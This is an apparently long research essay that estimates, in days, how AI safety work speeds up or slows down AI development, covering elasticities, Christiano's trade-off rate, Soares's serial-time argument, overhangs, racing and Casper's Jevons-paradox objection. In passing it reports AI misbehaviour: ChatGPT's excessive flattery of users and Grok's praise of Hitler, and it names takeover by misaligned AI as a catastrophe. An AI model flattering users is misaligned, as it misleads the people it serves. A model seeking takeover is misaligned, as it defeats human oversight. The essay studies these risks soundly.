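A stockpile of masks has almost no effect on any of the inputs to AI development. Most work on AI affects several of them, speeding up development in some ways and slowing it down in others. Comparing these effects requires a common unit, such as days of speed-up.

### The calculation

For each route by which the work could affect the pace of development:

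days gained = change in input × responsiveness × share not replaceable × duration

The change in input is a percentage, such as 0.2 percent more compute for frontier research. Responsiveness, which economists call elasticity, is the percentage by which progress speeds up when that input grows by 1 percent. The share not replaceable is the part of the change that would not have happened anyway, and the duration is the number of days the change lasts. A route that slows development gets a minus sign, and one that might not happen is weighted by its probability. The net effect is the sum over all the routes.

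Suppose a project gives frontier companies 0.2 percent more research compute for a year, half of which they would have bought anyway. If responsiveness is 0.5, the gain is 0.002 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 365 ≈ 0.18 days, or a little over four hours.

Many paths have several steps. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) multiply the elasticities along each path and then add up the results. For instance, if 1 percent more revenue buys 0.4 percent more research compute, and 1 percent more compute makes research 0.5 percent faster, then 1 percent more revenue makes research 0.2 percent faster. Long paths tend to have small effects because each step usually passes on only part of the change.

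The simple product overstates the gain when compute is growing quickly. In Gan's 18-month scenario, 1 percent more research compute would save 2.7 days by the simple product but only 1.7 by Gan's full formula. The extra compute does as much research as the company would otherwise do in 2.7 days at its average pace over the scenario. By the end, the company has far more compute and could do that research in 1.7 days. The difference is larger for big changes. Gan calculates that halving research compute would delay the end of the scenario by 7.5 months if total compute never grew, but by only 4.1 months if it doubled every six months.

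### Where the values could come from

Staff numbers, budgets and chip purchases can show how much an input to AI development has changed. The change has to be measured across all frontier developers, because a chip that moves from OpenAI to Anthropic adds nothing to the total.

Responsiveness is much harder to measure. Gan assumes a value of 0.5 for compute. For researchers, Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to estimate it from company spending. A sensible company would keep hiring as long as another dollar spent on researchers advanced the work more than another dollar spent on chips, so an input's share of the research budget should equal the responsiveness of research effort to that input. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models, which suggests a responsiveness of about 0.33.

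That figure could be too high. It describes research effort, which Cunningham and colleagues convert into better software roughly one for one because both have tripled each year. But Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that only half of recent AI progress came from better software, and the other half from more compute. If researchers affect only the software half, their responsiveness falls to about 0.17. The salary estimate also dates from 2024, and spending on compute has grown enormously since.

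The net effect could even be zero. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which the compute available for experiments determines how fast software improves, and the number of researchers makes no difference. This would be roughly right if every company had more good ideas than it had the compute to test.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how easily companies can replace compute with researchers. On its scale, zero means not at all and anything above 1 means fairly easily. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024, and companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an estimate of 2.58. But frontier models also grew, so a realistic experiment needed more compute. When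 Whitfill and Wu counted the experiments companies could afford instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

We can't tell from their data which version is right. They assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI spent about 90 percent of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs.

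| Basis for the value | Responsiveness to extra researchers |
|---|---|
| Only experimental compute matters, as in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 0 |
| Salaries are a third of costs, and software is half of progress | about 0.17 |
| Paul Christiano's guess | 0.3 |
| Salaries are a third of costs, and software is all of progress | about 0.33 |

Knowing what companies already do, and why, helps in estimating replaceability. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39 percent were about improving human feedback, 24 percent about interpretability and 13 percent about robustness. Only one involved deliberately creating misaligned models to study, and none was about safety among several interacting AI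 systems. Delaney and colleagues also considered whether each kind of work would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

An outsider who improves human feedback is therefore probably doing work a company would soon have done, while an outsider in a neglected area is harder to replace. These counts are a rough guide, since companies may keep their most useful research secret. They are also more than two years old, and companies now sell teams of AI agents, which gives them much more reason to study how agents interact.

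Replaceability is easy to count twice. If a rival would have published the same idea six months later, the idea has its full effect for six months and then none. A duration of six months already accounts for replaceability, so an estimator who uses it should not also reduce the size of the effect for that reason.

### Christiano's prior

In an online discussion, Christiano proposed a prior for safety research, meaning a starting estimate made before looking at the details of a case. He guessed that 10 percent more capabilities researchers would speed up progress by only about 3 percent, because of crowding and the importance of compute. He expected each safety researcher to contribute less, since they aren't trying to speed up progress. If a tenth of all researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about spillovers, he expected them to speed up progress by less than 1 percent.

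One percent of a year is under four days, so a researcher who accounted for 1 percent of this safety field would bring powerful AI forward by less than an hour for each year of work. Christiano repeated the general point in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, his defence of RLHF, but added that the details of a particular case could overturn it.

The prior leaves out what safety researchers would otherwise be doing. If all of them would have worked on capabilities, their absence slows capabilities research by about 3 percent, while their safety work speeds it up by less than 1 percent. On Christiano's numbers, the safety field slows AI development on balance if more than about a third of its members would otherwise have worked on capabilities.

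The same applies to compute. Gan reports that safety took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026. If the company would otherwise have used all of that compute for capabilities, and Gan's exponent is right, safety's share slowed capabilities research by about 3 percent. If only a quarter of it would have gone to capabilities, the slowdown was about 0.8 percent, which would roughly cancel the largest spillover Christiano allowed for.

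One objection is that safety researchers have had unusually valuable ideas. A participant in the discussion gave human feedback as an example and thought interpretability might become another, since it had inspired new designs such as H3. Christiano replied that clever ideas, from safety researchers or anyone else, had mostly been irrelevant to progress. He thought the field had persistently overrated them and underrated spending money on larger models.

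The objection has some merit, because an average depends heavily on a few big successes. If a third of safety researchers' work spilled over, and their ideas were three times as valuable as those of typical capabilities researchers, they would speed up progress as much as an equal number of capabilities researchers, by 3 percent instead of less than 1. That would still be only about 11 days a year for the whole field.

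Another objection is that the count should include helping to found OpenAI and Anthropic, which have made a large share of the past decade's progress. Christiano's prior covers only the accidental by-products of safety research. He thought people in AI safety had sped up AI mainly through deliberate capabilities work, especially the training of GPT-3.

Whether to include such cases depends on the decision. Someone who funds a whole movement should include them because the movement may produce another founder, but someone choosing between two interpretability projects can mostly ignore them unless one is more likely to lead to a new company. In either case, the calculation should treat founding a company as a separate route with its own probability, because averaging it into the spillover from ordinary research would make every research paper look dangerous.

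### When AI does much of the research

Christiano's prior is based on the number of people working on AI, but people do a shrinking share of AI research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In Forethought's scenario for full automation, 30 AI systems replace each researcher, and each system thinks 30 times as fast as a person. The systems replacing one researcher are therefore equivalent to 900 researchers, so adding 10 percent more people would increase total research labour by about 0.01 percent.

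People could still matter a great deal before automation is complete. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of interdependent tasks, some of which only humans can do. If AI finishes its own tasks very quickly, the human tasks limit the pace of research, and an extra person who can do them becomes more valuable.

The effect of safety work on the pace of AI development may increasingly depend on how it changes AI agents. If agents did half of all research work and a safety method made them 1 percent more productive by reducing their mistakes, research would go about 0.5 percent faster. That would save about 1.8 days over a year if nobody else would have found the method. A few people could have this effect because every copy of the agent would use their method.

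Adding more agents may not help as much as adding better ones. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two research teams doing the same work are hardly better than one. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of others. The number of agents that can usefully work at once therefore depends on how well developers can divide and combine the agents' work. Safety research that stops agents from misleading one another could raise that number, a spillover that a count of researchers would miss.

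AI that improves AI also affects how long a gain lasts. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. By then, AI models had gained about 16 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index since early 2025, so each point raised productivity by about 9 percent. If each point raised it by about 15 percent, progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. The staff probably overestimated their gains, but models have improved considerably since then.

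Below that threshold, progress depends on people and chips that come from outside, so part of any early gain fades. Above it, a discovery that puts developers a day ahead could keep them a day ahead, because every later step would also happen a day sooner. This kind of feedback preserves the gain but doesn't increase it.

### A worked example

Imagine a safety team as large as 1 percent of all frontier capabilities researchers. Its members would not otherwise have built AI models, and nobody else would have produced the same effects. All the numbers are illustrations, not estimates for a real team. In one year, the team could affect the pace of AI development in three ways:

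- **Ideas.** Responsiveness to researchers is 0.3, and one tenth of the team's work spills over into capabilities. Progress is 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03 percent, faster. Over a year, this saves about 0.11 days.
- **Rivalry.** There is a 1 percent chance that the team's results lead a company or government to start a rival programme, which brings powerful AI forward by 90 days. This adds 0.9 days on average.
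- **Release.** There is a 2 percent chance that the team finds a fault that delays a model by 30 days. Only a tenth of the delay reaches the frontier, because research continues in the meantime. This subtracts 0.06 days on average.

The expected net effect is a speed-up of about 0.95 days, almost all of it from the unlikely case of a rival programme. In about 97 percent of cases there is neither a rival programme nor a delay, and the team speeds up AI by only 0.11 days.

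| Change to the example | Ideas | Rivalry | Release | Net effect in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.11 | +0.90 | −0.06 | +0.95 |
| Extra researchers make no difference to progress | 0 | +0.90 | −0.06 | +0.84 |
| Half the team's work spills over | +0.55 | +0.90 | −0.06 | +1.39 |
| A release delay is ten times as likely | +0.11 | +0.90 | −0.60 | +0.41 |
| A rival programme saves 14 days instead of 90 | +0.11 | +0.14 | −0.06 | +0.19 |
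| The chance of a rival programme is 0.1% | +0.11 | +0.09 | −0.06 | +0.14 |
| The team also has a 1.1% chance of preventing a rival programme | +0.11 | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.04 |

Changing the responsiveness or the spillover affects the size of the speed-up but not its direction. The total stays positive even if a delay is ten times as likely. The direction changes in the last row, where the team is slightly more likely to prevent a rival programme than to start one. This could happen if its results convinced a government that it had time to be careful. A difference of about 0.06 percentage points between the two chances would be enough for the team to slow AI down overall.

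Nobody can estimate such chances that precisely. Suppose someone checked 100 similar projects and found that none had led to a rival programme. The true chance could still be as high as 3 percent per project, since at that rate there would be about a 5 percent chance of finding no cases among 100. At 3 percent, the rivalry route would add 2.7 days. The race models described earlier don't help much, because they show that the same information can calm one race and worsen another.

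The result also depends on what the team's members are assumed to have done otherwise. If one in five would have worked on capabilities, their absence from that work delays AI by about 0.22 days, twice as much as the team's ideas speed it up. If the team had no effect on rivalry, it would then slow AI development slightly. The net effect of a project that is very unlikely to influence governments or competitors may therefore have a predictable direction, which depends mostly on whom the project hires.

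### Checking estimates against the total

Estimates for individual projects should also make sense together. Christiano objected that Oliver Habryka's $10 billion estimate for ChatGPT left too little room for other events. He later qualified this in Habryka's defence, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, noting that the variances of independent causes add up but the sizes of their effects do not.

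Suppose AI investment varies with a standard deviation of $100 billion, which means that it typically differs from expectations by about that much. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. If 100 independent causes each have a standard deviation of $10 billion, the total is

√(100 × 10²) = 100 billion dollars

There could be as many as 100 independent causes of that size because their effects partly cancel, with some raising investment in a given year and others lowering it. If the effects simply added up, there could be only ten.

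Habryka estimated that $10 billion was 8–20 percent of the variation in AI investment. If that variation is a standard deviation, ChatGPT accounts for only 0.6–4 percent of the variance, so his claim was more modest than it looked.

But the check shows only that an estimate is possible. It also depends on the causes being independent, and events in AI often aren't. For instance, ChatGPT's success prompted Google to respond. If 100 causes each changed investment by $10 billion and always moved together, investment would vary by $1 trillion.

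Counterfactual effects can also add up to more than the total when several contributions are all necessary. If a new model arrives ten days sooner only because it has both a certain chip and a certain training method, removing either would delay it by ten days. Their counterfactual effects therefore sum to 20 days, although together they save only ten. Someone deciding whether to work on the training method should still count the full ten days, provided the chip will exist anyway.

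A similar check applies to the worked example. Christiano's hypothetical field, which makes up a tenth of all researchers, would contain roughly ten teams of that size. If each had a 1 percent chance per year of setting off a rival programme, the field would set off about one per decade. That rate isn't absurd given how OpenAI and Anthropic began, but those companies grew out of a wider movement and its funders. Few research teams have that much influence, so 1 percent is probably too high for a typical team.

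### Studies that could narrow the range

Citation tracing follows research from a paper to the people who use it. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024) traced 1,747 papers on subjects such as fairness, privacy and explainability into American patents and public code repositories. Of the 219 papers on explainability, 5.5 percent were cited in a patent and 55 percent had a linked repository. Papers took more than eight years on average to reach a patent and about one year to reach a repository.

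These figures can't be used directly as spillover rates. The typical paper had only one linked repository, which may often have been the authors' own code. Septiandri and colleagues also could not tell why a patent cited a paper, and a citation may be a courtesy. A better study of pace would read the capabilities papers that cite a few hundred safety papers and record whether each one borrowed a method, as H3 borrowed its tests. It would still miss any safety work that frontier companies use in secret.

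Event studies look for unusual price movements when news comes out. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 model releases by leading developers. Over the three trading days around a release, shares with high AI exposure beat those with low exposure by about 1.1 percent, after adjusting for the overall market. For 36 releases by other developers, the difference was about 0.3 percent. Someone could apply the same method to the publication of METR's time horizons or a major forecast.

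It would be difficult to choose the period over which to measure price changes. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after people had seen adoption figures and outside analyses. Prices moved almost at once when another Chinese model, Kimi K3, came out. Other important news also came out in both periods. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) deals with some of these problems by following prices from 15 days before each release and adjusting for market volatility, the tone of the news and how surprising the release was.

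The effects of policy publications are even harder to estimate. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) measured the volume of news about different AI risks and traced some of the peaks to government action, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act. A think tank's report usually appears among many other articles about the same law, so its effect on stock prices would be nearly impossible to isolate.

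Noise would also hide small effects. Suppose other news typically moves a group of AI shares by 2 percent in the chosen period. Averaging over 30 publications reduces this noise to about 0.4 percent, which is still too much to detect an average effect of 0.1 percent. That effect would be worth $10 billion if the companies were worth $10 trillion. A higher share price also doesn't necessarily mean more compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors' expectations finance most of what AI companies spend, but they found no good estimate of how a company's financing costs respond to better models, let alone to a safety paper.

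Surveys of buyers could show how much safety work increases demand, but existing surveys cover broader questions. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. In another study, people chose how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots, and their answers implied that chatbots are worth far more to users than companies earn from them. Neither result shows what a buyer would pay for a safer model. To find out, researchers could offer businesses a choice between products that differ in price, error rate and whether an outside group has tested them. They would also need to ask whether the businesses would otherwise spend the money on a different AI company's products.

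Career data could show how many people move into or out of capabilities work because of safety programmes. The MATS surveys record what some alumni do, but not what they would have done without the programme. A stronger study would compare applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one, and follow both groups for several years. No published study of AI safety programmes seems to have done this.

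AI companies could measure responsiveness directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, with AI agents replacing some of the people to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Trammell proposes having larger and larger groups of AI agents work on one problem for a fixed time, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when extra agents stop helping.

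None of these methods would reveal much about rare effects on rivalry, which matter most in the worked example. The best evidence of these effects may be records of how companies and governments made decisions, such as Altman's 2022 email about releasing a model before Stability AI. Researchers could search such records for mentions of safety papers, test results and forecasts, and note whether each encouraged someone to hurry or to wait. The count would probably be biased towards speed-ups, because a started programme leaves far more evidence than one nobody felt the need to propose.

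## When a change in pace outweighs the work's other benefits

A safety project that brings powerful AI forward by a day may still be worth doing if it makes that AI sufficiently safer. Deciding requires comparing the harm of losing a day with the benefit of a day's progress in safety research.

### The trade-off rate

Conjecture published *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* in 2023 as a criticism of arguments for advancing capabilities. In the comments, Paul Christiano proposed a way to make the comparison. If a project advances safety research by S days and brings powerful AI forward by a days, then

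value of the project = S − X·a

Christiano guessed that bringing AI forward by one day does about 10 times as much harm as advancing safety research by one day does good. By that estimate, a project that advances safety research by 30 days and AI by two days would have a net benefit equal to 10 days of safety research, since the faster AI development would offset 20 of the 30 days.

X can be much larger than 1 because people can use the time before powerful AI arrives for more than safety research. Governments can write laws, companies can improve their security, and the public can adapt. If safety research is one of three equally important kinds of preparation, losing a day of all three does three times as much harm as losing a day of safety research alone, so X is 3. If there are a hundred such kinds, X is 100. Christiano thought X had once been much less than 10, because little useful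 preparation was happening, and would rise as the world responded to AI. By that reasoning, it should be higher in 2026 than in 2023.

*Against racing to AGI* gives another reason to think X is large. It lists five kinds of AI catastrophe, and solving alignment would directly prevent only one, a takeover by misaligned AI. The others are deliberate misuse, a war to stop a rival from getting powerful AI, the collapse of institutions under repeated shocks, and a gradual transfer of power to systems that all follow instructions. Preventing these requires laws, treaties and public debate, which nobody can speed up at will.

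X could also be negative, if faster AI is good for the world. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett disagrees with most effective altruists about slowing AI and calls many of their empirical assumptions questionable. He has a financial interest as a founder of Mechanize, but a serious argument for his side draws on Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risk and step risk. State risk grows with each year spent in a dangerous situation, such as living with nuclear weapons, so AI that ended the danger sooner would reduce this risk. Step risk comes from the transition to a new technology, and hurrying increases it.

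Christiano also estimated how much of the safety field's benefit its accidental acceleration of AI cancels:

share of benefit cancelled = A × B × X

A is safety researchers' share of all AI researchers. B is how much they speed up capabilities by accident, as a share of how much they would if they tried. Christiano put A at 1–10 percent and B at 10 percent, so with X at 10, the acceleration cancels 1–10 percent of the benefit. He thought the true figure was nearer 1 percent, partly because computing hardware and experience with products also bring powerful AI closer. He added that researchers who avoid risky topics crowd into the remaining ones. Giving up 30 percent of topics would therefore do at least two to four times as much damage as doing a little less of everything.

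He thought people disagreed more about B than about X. Many in AI safety seemed to put B at 100 percent, and at 1,000 percent for the best alignment work. If A is 10 percent and X is 10, the harm from acceleration would equal the work's whole benefit when B is 100 percent, and ten times the benefit when B is 1,000 percent.

Other disagreements are really about S. *Dual-useness is a ratio* criticises RLHF for helping a lot with the kind of alignment that companies need to sell AI, but not much with the kind that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. Christiano thought most claims that safety work does net harm rest on similar doubts about how much the work improves safety. If those doubts are correct, the work isn't worth doing even if it has no effect on pace.

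### Soares's serial-time argument

In an October 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano said that if the only reason to want slower AI were to have more time for alignment research, alignment research could never do net harm. This assumes that progress on one part of the problem can make up for time lost on another, which Nate Soares of MIRI argued is often not the case.

In his example, aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years, in which each step depends on the one before, so adding people doesn't shorten a chain. The four chains can run side by side, so the whole job takes at least 25 years. Forty people could finish in that time, with four working on the chains and 36 on the rest.

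Suppose powerful AI is 26 years away, one year more than the research needs. A new project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work but brings AI forward by two years. AI now arrives after 24 years, a year before the chains can be finished, even though nine-tenths of the research is done. Without the project, the forty people would have finished in time. Soares therefore rejects the common defence that a project is good if it advances alignment more than capabilities.

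He thinks studying how existing models behave is mostly parallel work, because many people can make observations at once. Finding the right concepts is more serial. He doubts that a larger team could have produced something like general relativity without someone spending years rethinking the subject. Some fields have also needed a new generation of researchers before they could move on.

The example depends on several assumptions:

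- The date of powerful AI is close to the deadline. If AI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm, and if it were 15 years away, the chains would be unfinished either way.
- Someone is working on the chains. Extra time doesn't help if nobody has started.
- Capabilities research has no long chains of its own. One reader pointed out that if it does, safety work that speeds up only the parallel part of capabilities research won't bring AI forward much.
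- Safety requires the theory at the end of the chains. Another reader thought a practical craft might be enough, if researchers could align each generation of AI well enough for it to help align the next.

Christiano disagreed with Soares's claim that alignment is more serial than capabilities research, and said Soares had given no real evidence for it. *How hard a problem is alignment?* estimates that AI safety needs more person-years than the steam engine did but probably fewer than the Apollo programme, and that perhaps 10–20 percent of the work is done. Estimates like this don't settle the disagreement, because the remaining work could be almost all parallel or almost all serial.

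AI could also get through these chains of thinking faster. At 30 times human speed, the rate in Forethought's scenario for full automation, 25 years of thinking would take ten months. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* observes that many people who want a pause implicitly expect research to go faster later, since few of them think a pause could last indefinitely. If they are right, losing a day before AI can do this research matters much less than losing one afterwards. But people would have to trust the AI's work before they had finished aligning it, and *How hard a problem is alignment?* also advises against letting AI align itself unsupervised.

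### Less time with each generation of AI

Some people who favour racing argue that safety research depends on capable models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slower AI development would also slow safety research. *Against racing to AGI* answers that a race leaves researchers less time with each generation of models. Suppose a new generation normally appears every six months, and a race cuts this to three. When the fifth generation arrives, researchers have had 12 months instead of 24 to study the first four, which are no more capable than they would have been without the race.

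Racing also makes some safety research less useful. The paper uses a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe only while its capabilities stay below the level developers can handle safely. Evaluations can show that AI is about to reach that level, but this achieves little if competition prevents anyone from stopping. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, likewise argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make the next one safe, though it expects automated alignment research to help a lot.

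The paper is about races that might double the pace, but a single research project has a much smaller effect. If a project shortened Gan's 18-month scenario by a day and the reduction were spread evenly, researchers would have about eight fewer hours with a six-month generation.

The paper's case against racing also depends on whether rivals respond to restraint. In its illustrative scoring, two countries get 3 points each if neither races and 1 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing scores higher whatever the other country does, so restraint is better only if it makes the rival more likely to hold back. With these scores, restraint has the higher expected score only if the chance that both countries make the same choice is above two-thirds.

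### Overhangs and Conjecture's reply

Slower progress now can lead to faster and more abrupt progress later, because unused chips, money and abilities accumulate in the meantime. This is the overhang argument. Christiano used it to defend RLHF, arguing that without RLHF people would have underestimated AI for longer, then rushed to invest once they noticed. As in his estimate for AI agents, he expected much of any delay to disappear later. He told Patel that a one-year slowdown might lose half to two-thirds of its effect, which would leave powerful AI delayed by only four to six months.

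Christiano still thought in 2023 that a pause would be good, since governments had begun to prepare. But he thought it would do net harm if Nvidia kept making chips and companies kept building data centres during it. He also guessed that most safety work was no more than a tenth as valuable as work done closer to the danger would be. He therefore thought faster progress had probably been good until about GPT-3, because it would have given the world more time with weak but instructive systems.

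Conjecture agreed that progress had once been harmless but put the turning point at GPT-2. Its main reply in *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* was that there is no clear difference between removing an overhang and discovering new capabilities. Nobody knows which abilities are safe in which models. An ability that is harmless in GPT-3 might be dangerous in GPT-4, and developers who already know about it will build it into GPT-4 from the start.

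Conjecture gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step. It said that a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it spread, and that this delay slowed progress drastically. Christiano doubted both the history and the effect. He thought the technique spread at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it.

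Conjecture also argued that early gains compound. If a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment that grows by 20 percent a year, the extra will be more than $12 billion after ten years. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that compounding doesn't increase the number of days gained. If capability grows exponentially at rate k, a discovery that raises it by a fraction d brings every later level forward by

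ln(1 + d) / k

When capability doubles every year, a 1 percent gain saves about five days whether it comes now or in five years. Similarly, if all investment grows at the same rate, the extra $12 billion is not a larger share of the total than the original $2 billion was.

Shah is right about steady exponential growth, but Conjecture could still be right if early gains raise the growth rate, for instance by attracting researchers who would otherwise never have entered the field. One commenter described preliminary work at the research group AI Impacts on AI and other technologies, which suggested that a large advance doesn't change the later rate of progress. That counts against both Conjecture's claim about compounding and Christiano's view that developers will make up for lost time.

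Conjecture's strongest argument was that people will find plausible reasons to speed up AI more often than they should, because capabilities work brings money and prestige and one group can do it without anyone else's agreement. Conjecture wanted the case for speeding up AI to be "overwhelming". However, it was mainly concerned with deliberate acceleration, which Christiano also considered the bigger problem.

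### Casper's case against aligning superintelligence

Stephen Casper, a machine learning researcher joining Harvard as a professor of public policy, goes much further. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, he said he was fairly sure he would press a button to halt research on making superintelligent systems do what their creators want. The halt would cover research on automating alignment work and on supervising AI more capable than people. He exempted work that only removes abilities from a model, which he does himself.

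Casper supports a pause on AI development and puts the chance of catastrophe at 5–10 percent. But he expects most of the danger to come from the concentration of power and from reckless or malicious people. Like Critch, he thinks better alignment could help such people. He also thinks companies could have used what researchers knew by the end of 2023 to prevent ChatGPT's excessive flattery of users and the chatbot Grok's praise of Hitler in 2025. In his view, alignment research also lets companies claim to be addressing safety without changing their business.

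His most serious objection uses the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines could increase the total amount of coal burned, because people used engines more. In the same way,

total risk = amount of use × risk per use

If alignment research halves the risk per use but use more than doubles as a result, total risk rises. Casper finds it plausible that this is true of AI but gives no estimate. AI use has grown enormously, but much of that growth came from AI becoming more capable and lower in price, so it doesn't show how much alignment research contributed.

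Shapira objected mainly that opposing alignment research would complicate the campaign for a pause, which doesn't answer Casper's argument. Christiano had given a better answer to the same worry in the interview with Patel. He accepted that alignment makes all of AI more useful, including to an authoritarian government that now needs many people's cooperation. But he thought leaving AI unaligned was one of the most damaging ways to limit its use, because restricting compute or capabilities would reduce the same dangers without making an AI takeover more likely.

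This is a strong reply for a government, which can restrict compute, but an individual researcher usually can't and must decide whether alignment research helps when nobody has restricted compute. That depends mostly on how likely a takeover is compared with misuse. *When is AI safety research harmful?* advises people to continue if they are unsure, since a research programme is easier to stop than to start. One reader replied that a programme can be very hard to stop once people earn their living from it.

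### Safety methods that only cautious companies adopt

Some advocates of regulation worry that safety research can put a less careful company in the lead. Suppose a cautious company and a reckless one are equally advanced, and researchers invent a precaution that slows development by 10 percent. Only the cautious company adopts it, so it needs 20 months to do what its rival does in 18. The gap may then widen, because the better model attracts more investment and helps to build its successor. The frontier moves as fast as before, but the reckless company now leads it. As in the dangerous valley, a partial improvement in safety could leave the world worse off.

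The argument's weakest step is its assumption that caution makes a company fall behind. Reckless companies also adopt safety methods that improve their products, as they did with RLHF. Anthropic lost government business by refusing some military uses, yet by 2026 it was among the leading AI companies. The argument is more convincing for precautions that cost a lot and do little for customers, such as keeping a finished model out of use during months of testing.

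Even for these, the remedy is usually to make everyone adopt the precaution, and a government can't require a precaution nobody has developed. Christiano told Patel that when a company publishes its precautions and explains why they are needed, it gives regulators a model and makes it easier to see which competitors do less. The argument therefore supports doing more policy work alongside technical research, but gives little reason to do less research.

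### How small a speed-up can be ignored

Even a short speed-up can matter. Suppose safety research has a fixed deadline, as in Soares's example, and there is a 5 percent chance that AI will arrive in the year around that deadline. Bringing AI forward by one hour would have about a 1 in 175,000 chance of making the research too late. If that would kill all eight billion people, the one-hour speed-up would kill about 46,000 people on average. But an hour's progress on the longest chain of research steps that must be done in order would save just as many, so the harm from the speed-up has to be weighed against the benefit of the work that caused it.

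The safety team in the earlier worked example had 1 percent as many people as the frontier capabilities field. If the safety field is a tenth the size of the capabilities field, the team makes up 10 percent of the safety field. With the same responsiveness of 0.3, a year of the team's work advances safety research by 0.1 × 0.3 × 365, or about 11 days. The work can reasonably be treated as neutral on pace if the speed-up in AI development cancels less than a tenth of that benefit.

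| View | Speed-up that cancels the benefit | Speed-up small enough to ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Only safety research needs the time (X = 1) | 11 days | 1.1 days |
| Two other kinds of preparation matter equally (X = 3) | 3.7 days | 9 hours |
| Christiano's guess (X = 10) | 1.1 days | 2.6 hours |
| About a hundred kinds matter equally (X = 100) | 2.6 hours | 16 minutes |
| Soares, if the team shortens the longest chain by 11 days | 11 days | 1.1 days |
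| Soares, if others would finish the team's work in time anyway | Any | None |
| Overhang, if half of each day comes back and later days are worth twice as much | None | Any |
| Faster AI is good (X is negative) | None | Any |

The team's ideas alone brought AI forward by about 2.6 hours. On Christiano's guess, that is just at the limit of what can be ignored, but if X is 100 it cancels the whole benefit. Including the 1 percent chance of starting a rival programme, the expected speed-up was 0.95 days, which would cancel almost nine-tenths of the benefit on Christiano's guess. Someone who shares his view can therefore usually ignore the spillover of ideas, but not a 1 percent chance of creating a new competitor.

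For Casper, the size of the speed-up matters less than how much more people use AI. If the team's work made each use 1 percent less risky, total risk would fall as long as the work increased use by less than about 1 percent. For those who worry about uneven adoption, the gap between companies matters most. A precaution that slows a cautious company's research by 1 percent sets it back about five and a half days over Gan's 18 months, which would matter only if its lead over a reckless rival were about that short.
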